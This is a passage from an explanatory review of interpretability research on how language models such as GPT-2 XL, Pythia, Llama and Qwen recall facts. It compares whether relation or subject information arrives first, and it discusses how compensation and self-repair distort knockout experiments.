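| MLPs at the final token | – | 30% |

The shares leave out several components that lower the answer's score. How much each type of head matters varies a lot between relations. Removing the direct contribution of the subject heads raised the model's loss on the right answer by 17% for sports and by 250% for the country a landmark is in. The researchers also found all three types in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b.

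The behaviour of individual heads is the most persuasive evidence. One subject head in layer 22 promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about which country he is from. Relation heads promote many sports, or many countries, in nearly the same proportions for every subject. The MLPs behave similarly. For the Eiffel Tower, they promote Burkina Faso more than France.

The researchers also looked for the effect that the query account predicts, and found that some subject heads attend more to the subject when the question relates to the facts those heads extract. For example, a head in layer 17 that extracts facts about countries attends more to "Michael Jordan" when the prompt asks for a country or a city. But the researchers found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries, and judged the mechanism relatively unimportant in their examples.

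### Subject information in the relation words

A contribution from the relation tokens can also carry information about the subject. In Pythia-6.9b, a head in layer 26 attended only to the relation words, yet it promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Blocking attention from the relation words to the subject made the head promote the same set of sports for every player. Information about the player's sport had evidently already moved into relation words such as "sport".

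Results varied more for mixed heads in Pythia-2.8b. For the Colosseum, one head in layer 21 ranked "Italy" first from the relation words, but 78th after a similar block. Over 18 combinations of head and prompt, the right answer fell by a median of two places. The average fall was 167 places, nearly all of it due to a single case. So the subject does influence the relation words in this model, but often only slightly. *Summing Up the Facts* suggests that larger models may rely more on such indirect routes.

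Some of what a knockout counts as relation information in a subject-first prompt may therefore be about the subject.

### Relation-typical words build up late

*Relation Also Knows* added noise to the relation words in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, then restored the output of one layer at one position. Restoring it at the last relation token raised the answer's probability by an average of 2.23 percentage points across layers in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J. No other position in either model averaged more than 0.06. In Llama 2, the last relation token averaged only 0.06 and other positions at most 0.02, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion.

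This is also the final token, so the noise damages it directly. Repairs could therefore work best there even if nothing had moved from one word to another.

A second measurement gives more information about timing. For each relation, the researchers collected 200 typical answers from the database Wikidata. They then applied the logit lens to the final token at each layer and measured what share of the top 50 words were on the list. In GPT-2 XL, this share rose from the first layer until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Blocking the MLPs at the final token reduced it much more than blocking attention did, which agrees with the MLP behaviour in Pythia.

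Layer 36 is well inside the range of layers 24 to 45, where Geva and colleagues found most of GPT-2 XL's extraction heads. Relation processing therefore overlaps with extraction, and saying that the model finishes processing the relation before it starts processing the subject oversimplifies the order.

The overlap may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Once attention has copied "Paris" to the final token, the lens will probably also rank similar words such as "London" and "Rome" higher, and these are on the list of typical capitals. Part of the rise could therefore be a side effect of extraction. The overlap also does not refute the query account, because "capital of" could be available to queries by layer 10 while MLPs keep turning it into a list of cities for another 25 layers.

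An editing experiment in the same paper suggests that the relation remains prominent this late. The researchers changed the layer-36 MLP so that GPT-2 XL would give a new answer for one subject. They then tested other subjects in questions with the same relation. Before the edit, the model preferred the right answer to the new one for 78.6% of these subjects. After an edit that did nothing to protect them, it did so for 35.1%. The MLP's input at the final token must therefore be quite similar for different subjects when the question is the same.

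### "Poland" before "Warsaw"

In an example from Merullo and colleagues, an MLP changed "Poland" to "Warsaw" at the final token, which seems to reverse the order found in GPT models. If the subject is already there when the model applies "capital of", it can look as though the subject arrived before the relation.

The experiment doesn't establish whether the relation arrived before the subject, because it tracked only the subject and the answer, and the logit lens can easily miss a relation. The relation must have arrived before the MLP acted, since "Poland" alone would not lead the MLP to produce "Warsaw" rather than "Polish". The experiment does contradict the idea that the relation always selects the attribute at the subject's position. Here, attention copies the country to the final token, and the attribute is selected there afterwards.

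The prompts also matter, because the main ones show the model what kind of answer to give before the question begins. They contain a solved example, such as "Q: What is the capital of France? A: Paris", followed by the same question about Poland. Without an example, GPT-2 Medium still ranked "Poland" first in several late layers, but then ranked "The" first, as the start of a full sentence.

Merullo and colleagues saw the same crossing of subject and answer in models from the smallest GPT-2 to BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, typically about two thirds of the way through the model. The crossing appeared only for certain relations. These included capital cities, past tenses and capital letters, where each subject has one answer and each answer belongs to one subject. In GPT-2 Medium it did not appear for people's nationalities, countries' languages (as in "The official language of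 France is") or kinds of animal, although the model answered over 70% of the nationality and language questions correctly. Plurals gave a mostly negative result, even though they are also one-to-one.

They speculate that the same heads do the copying in both cases, which would reconcile this with Geva and colleagues' work. The heads would copy the attribute when the subject's state already contains it in usable form. Otherwise, they would copy the name, and a later MLP would have to derive the attribute from it. It would be worth testing this on the same facts with different wordings.

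### What each account can still explain

The additive account is consistent with relation information arriving first. In Pythia-2.8b, the top relation heads sit in layers 13 to 18 and the top subject heads in layers 17 to 21, so relation information would tend to arrive first even if the subject heads ignored it. The account also explains why the relation controls the answer first in Agarwal's swaps, without requiring any change in the later heads' queries. Suppose we insert a middle-layer state that favours languages in general into "The capital of France is". Later heads add "Paris", "French" and "Europe", and the model answers "French" because it is the only one of these that the inserted state also favours.

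The query account could still be right, because direct contributions to the answer's score can't reveal a query. A relation head in layer 13 might promote "city" and also cause a head in layer 17 to attend to "France", but its direct contribution would include only the promotion. The patching test in *Summing Up the Facts* doesn't settle the question, because it swapped the outputs of relation heads between subjects, which tests whether those outputs carry subject information. Swapping them between relations and checking whether later heads change their attention to the subject would test the query account. Results from larger models are more favourable to the account. In Niwa and colleagues' dated prompts, the heads whose attention to the subject changed most with the relation were the ones the answer depended on.

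Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, provide more ambiguous evidence. They trained simple classifiers to identify which of five relations a text expresses, using the attention heads' outputs at the position just before the answer. In three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, the classifiers were right 90% to 91% of the time with each head's whole output. With only the part that each head took from the last token of the subject, accuracy was about 65%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing. This would be expected if the relation influenced what heads take from the subject. However, the classifiers may be inferring the relation from the subject alone, because a film, for example, is more likely to be paired with a director than with a mother tongue. A fair test would use several questions about the same subject.

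The strongest support for the query account may be how early the subject is ready. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) froze the subject's state after a given layer and fed it to all the higher layers. Averaged over 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, the lowest layer at which they could do this and still get a correct answer was 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, which has 36.

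Slow enrichment of the subject plausibly explains late extraction in GPT-2 XL, but it is a much weaker explanation in Llama 3.1 8B if the subject is usually good enough by layer 5. A final token that can't yet form the right query would explain the delay, and so would extraction heads that training happened to place in the middle of the network. Most of the prompts put the relation first, so the early subject state may already contain information about the question.

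Hochman and colleagues also found signs that subject information leaves the subject's words early. They tested which layers have to pass correct information from the subject to later words, and the first layer was among them in about 15% of the computations they identified. Some of that information may go to the relation words before it reaches the final token, but the result hardly fits an account in which no subject information moves until the relation has arrived.

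The answer depends on what "extraction" means. Extracting something about the subject doesn't depend on the relation, as the "basketball" head shows. Extracting the right attribute does require the relation, but the model can apply it either before the lookup, through the query, or after the lookup, by addition or with an MLP. The relation has to arrive first only if the model applies it through the query. The existing evidence suggests that models use all of these methods, but nobody has measured in what proportions.

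An experimenter could isolate the query's effect with two prompts of equal length, "France has the capital city of" and "France has the official language of". The model would run on the language prompt, with its upper heads forced to use their attention weights from the capital prompt. The vectors at "France" are identical in the two runs, so the query can act on them only through these weights. If the model still answered "French" as confidently as before, the query would matter little. If "Paris" became much more likely, the relation would be steering attention as Geva and colleagues propose.

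### Redundant paths and compensation

Most of the evidence for the order comes from removing part of the model's computation and measuring the damage. That method underestimates a component's role if another component takes over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how often this happens in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. In 1,209 CounterFact prompts, they replaced one attention layer's output at the final token with its output from other prompts. They then compared the score the layer had been adding to the model's top word with the score the word lost.

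When part of the middle layers was removed, later parts of the network restored about 70% of what was lost. In one example, removing the output of layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more than it normally does. Late MLPs usually lower the top word's score, but they lowered it less when the word had less support, which also offset some of the loss.

An invented example shows how compensation by later layers affects a knockout curve. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 and blocking attention removes 2 points from its score. Without compensation, the probability would fall to 0.35, a drop of 56%. If later layers restore 1.4 of the 2 points, it falls only to 0.69, a drop of 14%. An experimenter who saw the 14% drop might conclude that the blocked attention hardly mattered.

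Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for single attention heads as well, in several model families and on ordinary text. It was incomplete, and it varied so much from one token to the next that no simple correction factor would work. On some tokens the model did better without the head. They attribute possibly 30% of the effect to the normalisation before the output layer, which divides the final state by a measure of its size. With $S$ and $S'$ as the divisors before and after the removal, and $\Delta D$ as the change in the head's direct contribution, the change in a word's score is

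$$\Delta = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

Removing a useful head usually makes the state smaller, so $S/S'$, the ratio of its size before removal to its size after, is slightly above 1, and the remaining contributions are scaled up by that ratio. Suppose a word has a score of 20, of which the head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 19.5, and a ratio of only 1.02 raises that to 19.89, so the score falls by 0.11 instead of 0.5. Rescaling has offset nearly four fifths of the loss without any other component taking over the head's function.

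Hochman and colleagues found redundancy at the subject's tokens too. They searched for small sets of layers that are enough to process the subject for a given fact, while feeding the skipped layers the states of a different subject. For 80% of the facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 83% in Qwen3 8B, a second set of layers also worked. This second set usually ended much later, near layer 14 on average in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. It is unclear whether the models ever use these alternatives in a normal run. Even if the answer survives when an experimenter disrupts the subject's early processing, the early layers may still be the ones that process the subject in a normal run.

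Compensation also affects the additive account, which is why its proponents removed only each component's direct path to the output. Components may still partly cancel each other, however. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues report that in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The correction grows or shrinks with the previous layer's contribution, so removing that contribution also removes part of the correction. The contributions still sum to the total score, but a head's share of it is less meaningful if the next layer cancels part of that share. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Phi and didn't test Pythia or GPT-J, so the head shares from Pythia-2.8b may be sound for that model but a poor guide to Llama 3.

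In comparisons of order, compensation is probably greater when attention is blocked in lower layers, because more layers remain that can attend to the same words again or make up the lost score. This would push the peaks of knockout curves towards the upper layers, so it can't have produced GPT-2 XL's early relation peak. The subject curve is more vulnerable to this bias, because compensation could hide an early transfer of subject information.
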